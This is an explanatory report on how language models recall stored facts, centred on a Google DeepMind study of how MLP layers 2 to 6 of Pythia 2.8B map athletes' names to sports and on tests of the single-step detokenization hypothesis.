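# How language models look up stored facts: the single-step and hashing hypotheses

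## What happens inside a language model when it recalls a fact?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a reasonably capable model puts most of its probability on "basketball", without looking anything up in a database. The link between Michael Jordan and basketball is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that an optimisation procedure adjusted during training until the model's predictions fitted a very large body of text. Researchers call the step from name to answer factual recall. They usually write a fact as a triple: a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball).

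Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have located this step fairly well, but it is much less clear how the weights carry it out.

### From text to prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. "Michael" and "Jordan" are one token each, while rarer names are split into several. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the start of the computation. In Pythia 2.8B, a small model from 2023 that much of the later evidence comes from, the list has 2,560 numbers. "Jordan" has the same embedding whether the text is about the basketball player or the country.

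Each token position then carries its own vector up through a stack of layers. A layer computes two outputs, one from attention and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and adds both to the vector already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. So for the Jordan prompt, information pointing to "basketball" has to reach the final position, at "of".

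Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which scores the current position against itself and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted mix of the information at those positions. Because information moves only from left to right, the "Michael" position never receives anything from "Jordan", and the "Jordan" position is the first where the two parts of the name can be combined. The answer has to appear four tokens later.

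The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of a wide row of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries. Neuron *i* has a vector of input weights kᵢ and a vector of output weights vᵢ, and the whole layer computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ + c

where x is the incoming vector and bᵢ and c are constants fixed in training. The dot product kᵢ · x is large when x points in the same direction as the neuron's input weights. The activation function σ then decides how much of that gets through: the simplest one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, and the GELU in Pythia is a smoothed version of it. The result scales vᵢ, and the layer adds up the scaled vectors of all its neurons. Without σ the layer would collapse into a single matrix multiplication and could treat a name only as the sum of its parts.

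### How researchers read the vectors

Many properties seem to correspond to directions in the residual stream, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model has, for example, a "plays basketball" direction, and the vector at "Jordan" extends unusually far along it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment which suggests that such directions influence the model's behavior. Researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

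Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons or dimensions. A vector with 2,560 entries has room for only 2,560 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, with some interference between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give superposition as one likely reason why single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

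A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained a probe on the vectors of 80% of its athletes and tested it on the other 20%, to find out whether an athlete's sport is readable after a given layer. Guessing among the three sports would score about 33%. A good score means that the information is present in readable form, though later layers may not use it.

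Ablation tests whether the model uses a component by replacing the component's output and measuring how the prediction changes. Setting the output to zero is crude, because many neurons have an average output far from zero. Substituting that average removes what was specific to Michael Jordan with less disruption to the rest of the computation. A small effect is hard to interpret, because other components can sometimes compensate.

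Path patching is narrower: it changes what one component passes to another and leaves the component's other connections alone. For instance, a researcher can cut the layer 2 MLP's influence on the layer 4 MLP while attention heads in later layers still receive the layer 2 output unchanged. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues note in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that such work starts by selecting particular inputs and components, so its findings may not carry over to untested inputs.

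### Enrichment, then extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used tools like these in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to develop the account of recall that later studies start from. In their account, early and middle MLP layers process the Jordan prompt by adding many attributes of Michael Jordan to the vector at "Jordan", the last token of the subject. Meanwhile, the relation, "plays the sport of", reaches the final position, "of". Attention heads in the upper layers then pick out the sport from the "Jordan" vector and carry it to "of".

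The researchers tested GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion) on about 1,200 queries each, using only queries that the model already answered correctly. They first blocked attention from the final position to the subject tokens over a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the final position before information about the subject.

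To see what the subject's last token held by then, the team treated its vector as if it were the final layer's output and listed the highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. For "Joe Montana", the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. At the last subject token, this share rose to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's raw embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers in between must supply most of the attributes. Zeroing the MLP outputs over ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

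The last step is extraction. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the model's eventual answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention layer's update to the final position. The same was true of MLP layers in 31.3% of queries. In the attention cases, the answer ranked first in the update but about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were not simply copying that vector's top-scoring token.

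The division of labour between MLPs that store facts and attention heads that retrieve them is not clean, because some of the storage appears to lie in attention. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights mapped a token of the subject to the attribute. They also acknowledge that reading intermediate vectors through the output vocabulary is an approximation, and that it is least accurate in the early layers. The ablation result depends on this approximation, because the quantity that fell by 88% was the share of related vocabulary.

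### MLP layers as key-value memories

The finding that MLPs supply the attributes fitted an earlier interpretation of the MLP formula. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating each neuron's input weights kᵢ as a key and its output weights vᵢ as the value stored under that key. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer.) An input that matches a key retrieves the value in proportion to the match. The formula is almost the same as that of an earlier design called a neural memory, which differs only in forcing the match scores to sum to one. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they have plenty of room to store facts.

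To find out what activates the keys, the team sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most strongly. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

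The values were harder to interpret. The team converted each value into a ranking of next tokens, then compared the top-ranked token with the one that followed the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to about 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but the great majority of neurons still had no match.

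The same experiments suggest that an MLP's "key-value memory" generally works by adding up many values rather than by storing one fact per neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, which is hundreds at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's combined top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it.

Adding up values brings a difficulty that is easiest to see in a simpler device, the linear associative memory. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, trace it to work from 1973. One matrix M stores many key-value pairs as a sum of outer products, M = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Presenting the key kⱼ returns

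M kⱼ = (kⱼ · kⱼ) vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ

Retrieval is exact if the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, because the second term is then zero. When keys overlap, each retrieval also returns a little of the other stored values. Names overlap a lot, because a key made by adding the vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan" shares a component with the key for every other Michael. The fact-editing method ROME treats an MLP's output weights as this kind of memory.

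### What newer work confirms

Both accounts predate 2024 and rest on models that are now small and old. In the broadest recheck at hand, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject's embedding so that the model lost the answer, then restored one component at a time to its original state and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. In the GPT family and the LLaMA models, early MLP layers at the last subject token mattered most, as the older work had found, though early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had a large effect.

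The team concluded that Qwen models keep many of their facts in early attention, but their evidence was mixed. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they severed the layers where the effect was most concentrated. Severing the MLP layers removed 83.6% of the effect, while severing the attention layers removed 8.3%. They attributed the smaller figure to attention's ability to pass information along other routes. In a different test, however, zeroing attention outputs over five consecutive layers sharply reduced subject-related predictions.

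But early attention also has to bring "Michael" to the "Jordan" position before any MLP can respond to the pair. Removing early attention would wreck recall even if every fact were stored in the MLP weights, so the zeroing test does not show where the facts are stored. Choe and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between model families remains unexplained. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, which leaves today's largest systems untested.

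*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) also associates recall with early and middle layers. It reports that disabling the components it identified lowered factual accuracy by 15% while barely affecting reasoning. This is weak evidence because the dataset has 60 prompts, only half of them recall tasks, and the methods describe experiments on one Qwen model, although the abstract claims results for three model families.

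Researchers still use the key-value reading to describe what an MLP does. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same decomposition into keys and values, and Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) uses a related form, a lookup weighted by similarity, to build fact-storing MLPs by hand.

### What the picture leaves open

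None of this explains how the weights get from a name to a sport. By the time the relevant MLP layers act, the "Jordan" position holds roughly the sum of a vector for "Michael" and a vector for "Jordan". Suppose a purely linear function f gave each name a basketball score. It would have to satisfy

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

because the same four tokens appear on both sides. Any credit that the two real players earned would turn up again, in total, on two names that belong to no known player. The activation functions have to break this equality somewhere, and the key-value formula permits many ways of doing it.

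In December 2023, a Google DeepMind team set out two hypotheses about how a model looks up facts and tested them on Pythia 2.8B, where they had found that MLP layers 2 to 6 map an athlete's name to a sport. The single-step hypothesis is that many neurons each recognise a set of names directly from the tokens and output the associated facts, and these outputs add up to the right answer. The hash-and-lookup hypothesis is that early layers first turn each name into a nearly random code that barely overlaps with any other name's code, and later layers map the codes to facts.

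"Hashing" here means applying a hash function, which turns any input into an output that looks random. A hash table uses a hash function and stores data under its output, so the model's counterpart to a hash table would be the hashing and the lookup together.

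## Which layers turn an athlete's name into a sport?

Both hypotheses concern the MLP layers that turn an athlete's name into a sport, so testing them requires knowing which layers those are and what input they receive. A Google DeepMind team (Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah) investigated this in Pythia 2.8B by removing or simplifying parts of the model one at a time and checking how often the rest still picked the right sport. They narrowed it down to five MLP layers whose input, for a two-token name, is close to the sum of two token vectors.

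### The athletes and the prompt

The team chose athletes because a single token of a name rarely determines the sport, and because each sport has many players to compare. Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could name the sport for many athletes. Every prompt began with a worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the same sentence about another athlete with the sport left blank. Without the example, the model gave a lot of probability to "his" or "her" as the next word. Golf was a neutral choice because the athletes studied all played baseball, basketball or American football.

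The researchers started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept the 1,500 for whom the model put more than 50% of its probability on the correct sport. They acknowledge that this filter probably introduced some bias. If the model had stored nothing about 1,000 athletes and picked one of three sports at random, it would be right about 333 times, and those guesses would enter the dataset as stored facts. The 50% threshold reduces the problem, because a model that hasn't stored an athlete's sport should usually spread its probability more widely. But it would not exclude a confident guess based on a surname the athlete shares with a famous player.

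### Reading the sport off the name

The team worked backwards from the answer. They paired a prompt about the basketball player Tim Duncan with one about an athlete from another sport, such as the baseball player George Brett. At the final position of the Duncan prompt, they replaced the direct contribution of one attention head or MLP layer to the output with its contribution on the Brett prompt. They then measured the change in the gap between the scores for "basketball" and "baseball". Only a few components had much effect. The most influential attention heads mostly attended from "of" to the last token of the name, so the sport had to be present there already.

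One head, L16H20, stood out. (The label means head 20 in layer 16, with both numbered from zero.) At the final position, it moves the sport from the name to the prediction. It also acts at the name's last token, where it attends to its own position and writes out information that later heads, such as L21H9, use.

Once a head attends to a single position, its effect on the vector there is a fixed matrix W. The team could therefore calculate a score for each sport s directly from the model's weights:

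score(s) = uₛ · W(x − x̄)

Here x is the vector at the last name token, x̄ is the average of that vector over the prompts, and uₛ is the vector the model uses to score the token for sport s as an output. The predicted sport is the one with the highest of the three scores. This linear probe needs no training on athletes, so it is much harder to overfit than an ordinary probe. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with the probe reduced accuracy from 100%, which the filter had guaranteed, to 98%. L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier part of the name, so the team thinks that some of the misclassified athletes have long names which identify them before the last token.

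### Narrowing the lookup to five MLP layers

The same probe also works on earlier layers, with about 90% accuracy after layer 6 and little improvement after layer 8. This was slightly puzzling, because the MLPs in layers 8, 11 and 13 contributed a lot to what L16H20 read. The team hypothesizes that these later MLPs amplify a sport that earlier ones have already looked up. Layer 6 is a somewhat arbitrary place to stop. The team says almost any layer from 4 to 15 would have worked, though the gains diminish after about layer 5.

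Two further simplifications isolated the MLPs. First, the researchers removed the prompt and gave the model only a start-of-text marker and the athlete's name. Accuracy fell only a little, so the model mostly looks up the sport when it processes the name, even if nothing in the text calls for it. Second, they replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, which also had little effect, but ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely damaged performance. The first two layers evidently combine the parts of the name, and the MLPs can then do most of the remaining computation at the last name token on their own.

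With both simplifications in place, the probe scored 85% after layer 6 and up to 94% when the team included more layers.

### What the lookup receives

The team then simplified the first two layers. In Pythia, attention and the MLP in a layer take the same input and work in parallel. The MLP in layer 0 receives only the embedding of the token at its own position, so a table with one entry per token could replace it without changing the model's output. The MLP in layer 1 could respond to both names, because attention in layer 0 has already moved information about the first name to the last name's position. Replacing this MLP's output with an average lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

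For names of exactly two tokens, the team also froze the attention patterns, so that each head used its average attention weights whatever the name was. This had little additional effect on accuracy. The input to layer 2 is then

x = a(first name) + b(surname) + c

where c is a constant. If e(t) is a token's embedding and m(t) is the output of the layer 0 MLP for that token, the two functions are

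b(t) = e(t) + m(t)

a(t) = A₀e(t) + A₁(e(t) + m(t))

A₀ and A₁ are the fixed matrices of the attention heads in layers 0 and 1, weighted by average attention. They map "Duncan" to different vectors as a first name and as a surname, so the sum preserves the order of the two tokens. The team suspected that longer names might simplify similarly but did not pursue the idea.

| What remains of the model | Where the probe reads | Accuracy |
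|---|---|---|
| Everything | no probe; the model's own answer | 100%, because of the filter |
| Everything up to the probe | layer 16 | 98% |
| Everything up to the probe | after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 onwards | after layer 6 | 85% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 onwards | after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, with the layer 1 MLP averaged out | after layer 6 | 81% |
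| The same, with the layer 1 MLP averaged out | after layer 15 | 90% |

The plain sum makes the reduced model a good test of the two accounts, because no linear score on such a sum can respond to a particular pair of names. Single tokens do carry some information, and the team found that even the raw embedding of a surname often contains some information about the sport. But anything that depends on "Michael" and "Jordan" occurring together has to arise in MLP layers 2 to 6, because no other part of the reduced model can respond to the pair.

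The main weakness is that many different combinations of neurons could produce the right answers. The five layers have 10,240 neurons each, or about 51,000 for 1,500 facts (34 per athlete), and each fact is only a choice among three sports. Pythia also uses the same neurons for every other kind of text, so activity that looks like noise in this task may be useful elsewhere. Finally, the lookup subnetwork gets 15% of the athletes wrong, or 19% without the layer 1 MLP, and the full model may handle those names in some other way.

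### Do other models combine names in the same way?

Kamoda and colleagues studied the first step, the gathering of tokens, in GPT-2 small without running the model on any text. They split the score that determines attention in the first layer into six terms. Some depend on the two tokens, some on their positions and some on both. The term that matters most for names is

eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ)

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, W is a matrix fixed by the head's weights, and the σs are normalising factors. The researchers could set the current token to "Jackson" and rank all 50,257 vocabulary tokens by this term. In head 7, the top three were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

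To check this beyond a few examples, the researchers tested how well the term separates token pairs that occur together in a large web corpus from pairs that do not. Head 7 scored 0.88 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but several of the other eleven heads scored at or below chance. The position terms added a general preference for nearby tokens. Together, these terms make a head attend to nearby tokens that tend to form a name or word with the current one.

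This complicates the plain sum, because if "Jackson" attends more strongly to "Michael" than to an unrelated first name, the attention weights already contain some information about the pair before any MLP has acted. In Pythia, freezing the attention patterns removed exactly this information, and accuracy hardly changed. The GPT-2 analysis also covers only the first of the model's 12 layers, and Kamoda and colleagues point out that it relies on a way of encoding positions that many newer models do not use.

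Another part of the simplification depends on Pythia's design. In LLaMA and Qwen models, the MLP receives the output of attention in its own layer, so even the layer 0 MLP can respond to both names. Researchers would need further tests before treating that MLP as a second embedding table in an equivalent circuit.

### Several mechanisms produce the final answer

L16H20 is also only part of how Pythia arrives at "basketball". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the output side of the same model with 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as a person's sport or a landmark's country. (Nanda also led the athlete study, so the two are not fully independent.) They found four kinds of contribution at the final position:

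- Subject heads read attributes from the subject. L16H20 is one of them: it extracts "basketball" and "NBA" for Michael Jordan and nothing for Stephen Hawking.
- Relation heads read the relation and raise many possible answers at once, such as a whole range of sports.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers also raise many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one.

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, excluding several components that lowered it. One subject head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

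A probe built from one subject head gets 98%, even though subject heads as a group supply so little, because it only has to choose among three sports. Raising the scores of all sports together helps the model pick "basketball" over "his", but not over "baseball". Chughtai and colleagues also cut each group's direct path to the output and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the right answer's probability falls. On the sport prompts, cutting the subject heads raised the loss by 17%, against 254% for relation heads, 346% for mixed heads and 483% for MLPs. The athlete circuit therefore explains how Pythia distinguishes between sports, but leaves out most of what makes it name a sport at all. That omission matters little for the lookup in layers 2 to 6, which uses only the name.

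The same types of head appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. In Pythia 6.9B, the largest of the three, a relation head that attended only to the relation tokens still favoured the correct sport. This preference disappeared when the researchers blocked attention from those tokens back to the name, so earlier heads had evidently copied the athlete's sport onto the relation tokens. Relation heads in the 2.8B model generally did not use this route.

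### How far do the layers generalise?

None of the work considered here repeats the full athlete reduction across model families. The wider comparisons test a coarser claim, that early MLPs at the last subject token matter most for recall. The main challenge to this claim comes from Choe and colleagues, who concluded that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

To test whether attention matters only because it brings the parts of a name together, Choe and colleagues used 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Early attention still had a larger effect in Qwen than in the GPT family, which rules out the simplest version of that explanation. But a head can also attend to its own position and copy the token's embedding. Restoring such a head after adding noise would give later MLPs a clean copy of the name to look up, even if the head stored no facts. The severing results fit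 this reading better. Severing the most influential MLP layers removed 84% of the effect in Qwen, compared with 70% in GPT-2 XL and 89% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so by this measure Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as the others do.

The split does not follow model families neatly either. Blocking early attention clearly reduced recall-related output in LLaMA-3.2-3B too. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, and none consistently predicted which pattern a model would show.

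Newer work again finds that MLPs contribute most, at least in the models it covers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied the same noise-and-restore method to LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. In all four, the main early site was the MLP at the last subject token. Early attention also contributed, but less, in Qwen and in Dream, which started training from Qwen's weights. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), using attribution experiments, likewise found that early MLP and attention layers at the subject were active in every language model tested.

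The size of the attention effect is uncertain, even within a single model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a very large early attention effect at the subject in both LLaDA and Dream, alongside an early MLP peak. In Dream, the attention effect is concentrated in layers 0 to 5. That study restored one layer at a time, while Park and Jo restored several neighbouring layers together, which may account for some of the difference between their results.

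Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ran the most detailed recent test in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For individual facts, they searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest sets of layers that could produce the answer. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the vectors at the name needed no more processing for the model to answer "German". Then they passed the name through as few of the earlier layers as possible, and filled the skipped ones with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, where the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

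For most facts, the necessary processing ended in the early to middle layers, which is consistent with the Pythia results. It almost always took more than one layer but often skipped some, and the layers used varied from fact to fact. When the researchers let the search continue into later layers, most facts also had at least one alternative path that worked, usually a longer and deeper one. Since each "layer" in the search includes both attention and its MLP, we can't tell from these results which of the two does the lookup.

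The reduced model's accuracy shows that layers 2 to 6 are sufficient for most athletes. But some athletes may not need all five layers, and the full model may have another route to the same sport. "Layers 2 to 6" may therefore be an imprecise description of where Pythia keeps a particular fact.

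## Does each neuron recognise a name in a single step?

In the single-step account, neurons recognise names directly from their tokens, without using intermediate results from other MLP layers. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this account in Pythia 2.8B in 2023 and concluded that it was clearly false. The researchers had deliberately stated the account in a strong form and had not expected it to hold exactly. But only one of the three results is strong evidence against it, and other studies have found neurons that fit parts of it.

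The team's full name for it is single-step detokenization, where detokenization means combining tokens into the words or names they spell. Kamoda and colleagues trace the term to a 2022 study of neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as two tokens, "Libert" and "arian".

### One neuron as an AND gate

Let is_michael be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let is_jordan do the same for the surname. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1 computes

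ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1)

For Michael Jordan, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For Michael Smith or Keith Jordan, it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and for a name with neither token it is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron is therefore an AND gate, active only when both tokens are present. If its output weights point in the "plays basketball" direction, the neuron recognises the name and supplies the sport. The output weights can also be a sum of several directions, so the neuron could supply Jordan's team, league and shirt number too. Pythia uses GELU, which works in much the same way as ReLU.

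Writers still explain factual recall in a similar way. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which a single MLP combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a Michael Jordan feature, and that feature's output weights encode the facts about him.

A separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, so the single-step account lets athletes share neurons. A neuron that covers both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan could compute

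ReLU(is_michael + is_tim + is_jordan + is_duncan − 1)

This is equivalent to (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan). It equals 1 for both players, but also for Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan. Other weights can remove one of these false alarms, but not both. Because the neuron's value before the activation function is a linear score, the two real names have the same total as the two swapped ones. So if both real names get a positive value, at least one swapped name must too.

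A neuron of this kind produces more false alarms as it covers more athletes. If it covers 30 athletes with 30 different first names and 30 different surnames, it responds to 900 combinations of first name and surname, 870 of which are unintended.

### How many unreliable neurons could give a reliable answer

Sharing also muddles the output. The neuron above adds Tim Duncan's facts to the residual stream whenever the name is Michael Jordan, and some of those facts, such as the team, are wrong for Jordan. The account deals with this by giving each athlete many neurons and grouping him with different athletes in each. Here is an invented example with three neurons that all respond to Michael Jordan:

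| Neuron | Also responds to | Basketball | Baseball | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tim Duncan, George Brett | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Tom Brady, Joe Montana | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Tim Duncan, Derek Jeter | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Each neuron adds one point to the sport of every athlete it covers. Neuron B alone would give football the highest score. When the points from all the neurons are added up, Jordan's all go to basketball while the other athletes' are scattered across sports, so basketball has the highest total. This resembles bagging, a machine-learning method that averages many weak predictors.

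How reliable would such a vote be with realistic numbers? The estimate below is this report's own, not Google DeepMind's. Suppose there are N neurons and M athletes, and each neuron covers n athletes chosen at random. Each athlete then has k = Nn/M neurons, which give his own sport k votes. The same neurons also cast k(n − 1) votes on behalf of other athletes. With three equally common sports, each of those votes is equally likely to increase the right sport's lead over a given rival by one, reduce it by one or leave it unchanged. The average effect is zero and the variance is 2/3 per vote, so

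lead ÷ noise = k ÷ √(2k(n − 1)/3) ≈ √(1.5N/M)

where the noise is the standard deviation of the lead and the approximation holds when n is well above 1. The number of athletes per neuron drops out. Covering more athletes gives each of them more neurons, but it also makes every neuron noisier, and the two effects cancel.

With 1,500 athletes and the roughly 50,000 neurons in MLP layers 2 to 6, the right sport's lead would be about 7 times the noise, and the vote would almost never go wrong. With 50,000 athletes, the lead would be only 1.2 times the noise. The right sport would still win about 82% of the time, but only because there are just two other sports.

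This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the false alarms. If Tim Jordan were a real baseball player, the neuron that covers Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add two wrong votes to his total. Even so, the arithmetic gives no reason to dismiss the single-step account for a set of 1,500 athletes, though experiments are needed to show whether Pythia works this way.

### Do the MLP layers depend on each other?

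If every relevant neuron responds directly to the tokens, MLPs 2 to 6 could run in parallel, and one very wide layer could replace them. Cutting the connections between these MLPs should then not harm performance.

Google DeepMind used path patching to cut these connections one pair of layers at a time, replacing what passed between the two MLPs with an average. They then measured the accuracy of the sport probe after layer 6, the full model's accuracy and loss, its accuracy when choosing only among the sports, and how much its output probabilities changed.

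Performance dropped significantly, especially when the team cut paths that start at MLP 2. The loss and output probabilities changed much more than the accuracies. The team had expected this, because when many components contribute to one answer, removing one rarely changes the top answer, though it lowers that answer's probability.

The researchers call this dependence between the layers weak evidence against the single-step account, although finding no dependence would have strongly supported it. They describe a variant of the account that would produce the same result, in which MLP 2 always adds a second copy of the surname's embedding, whatever the first name is. Training would then fit the weights of MLP 3 to an input with a doubled surname embedding. Cutting the path between the two layers would remove the extra copy and disrupt MLP 3, even though MLP 2 had computed nothing about the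 pair of names.

Another of the team's measurements is relevant to this variant. If MLP 2 only transformed each token in a fixed way, its output would be the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The team measured how far each MLP's output departs from such a sum, on a scale from 0% (an exact sum) to 100% (no trace of one). Most of the MLPs scored 60% to 70%, and MLP 2 scored slightly lower. MLP 2 therefore does much more than transform each token in a fixed way.

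That still doesn't settle what the later layers use. MLP 2's output could contain a plain sum that MLP 3 depends on, along with a pair-specific remainder that matters only for other kinds of text. Averaging the path removes both, so to separate them, researchers could replace MLP 2's output with the closest plain sum. If the later layers then worked normally, the variant would still be possible. If they failed, they must depend on something that MLP 2 computes from the whole name.

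### Do the same neurons supply every fact about Michael Jordan?

A neuron that recognises Michael Jordan from the tokens in his name does so regardless of which fact about him the model retrieves later. The single-step account therefore implies that the neurons that matter for his sport matter equally for his team and shirt number.

The team found it hard to collect other facts for many athletes, so they concentrated on Jordan. They found nine facts that Pythia could complete, which Google DeepMind lists in a footnote:

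- his sport (basketball), his league (the NBA) and his team (the Chicago Bulls);
- the state where he went to college (North Carolina) and the year of his NBA draft (1984);
- an Olympics at which he represented the US (1992) and his shirt number (23);
- the team he owned (the Charlotte Hornets) and the film he starred in (*Space Jam*).

They replaced the activation of each neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 at the "Jordan" position with its average over all 1,500 athletes, one neuron at a time. Each time, they recorded the change in the log probability of the first token of every answer. For each pair of facts, they then calculated the correlation between the neurons' effects on one fact and their effects on the other.

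The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year and the Olympic year. This may be because both answers are years, though the researchers say they would not have predicted it. They concluded that if neurons of this kind exist, each supplies only some of the facts about Jordan.

This conclusion is less secure than it seems, because a shared neuron's effect on any one fact would be mostly noise. In the voting model above, a neuron that is active for Jordan contributes one vote for the right answer plus a random amount, with variance 2(n − 1)/3, from the other athletes it covers. For a different fact with three equally likely answers, it again contributes one vote plus a random amount, unrelated to the first. If only a small share of all neurons are active for Jordan, the correlation across neurons comes to about

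1 ÷ (1 + 2(n − 1)/3)

This is 0.6 if each neuron covers two athletes, but only 0.05 if it covers 30. So the correlation could be close to zero even if exactly the same neurons supplied both facts.

The researchers acknowledge that a correlation coefficient can hide structure, so they also looked at scatter plots, where they saw "seemingly no relation" either. This only partly answers the objection, because two different patterns would both show no slope. If 30 athletes shared each neuron, most neurons would sit near the centre of the plot, and the ones that mattered for Jordan would spread out in every direction. If separate neurons supplied the two facts, the outlying points would lie along the two axes.

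A better comparison would correlate the sizes of the effects and ignore their direction. In the same model with n = 30, shared neurons would give a correlation of about 0.6, and separate neurons would give roughly zero. The team does not report this comparison.

The objection is weaker for several of the nine facts because they have many possible answers. There are far more shirt numbers and draft years than sports, so a neuron that promotes other athletes' answers would rarely also promote Jordan's number or the closest competing answer. With 30 equally likely answers to each question, the expected correlation rises from 0.05 to 0.34. Very low correlations between facts of this kind are therefore evidence against the single-step account, though much weaker evidence than if each neuron responded only to Jordan.

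The researchers caution that when a single neuron is removed, other components may compensate for the loss. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes a way to find such cases. The method collects neurons that can each be suppressed without significantly lowering the probability of the right answer, then suppresses them in pairs. Suppressing some pairs lowers the probability significantly, an effect that testing neurons one at a time would miss.

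### Do the neurons that supply the sport compute the ANDs?

The team's last test gives the strongest evidence. In the single-step account, the neurons that pass the sport to head L16H20 (the head used to build the sport probe) must themselves detect the combination of first name and surname. If earlier layers have already detected it, there is an intermediate step.

To distinguish these cases, Google DeepMind used a measure called non-linear excess. It captures how much more strongly a neuron responds to two tokens together than their separate effects would suggest. Let A mean that the first name is Michael, let B mean that the surname is Jordan, and let E be the average value over all names that meet a condition:

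excess = E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

The excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for an AND gate and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for a neuron that responds to either token. It is zero for any quantity that is the sum of an effect of the first name and an effect of the surname. The last term cancels out the neuron's average activation.

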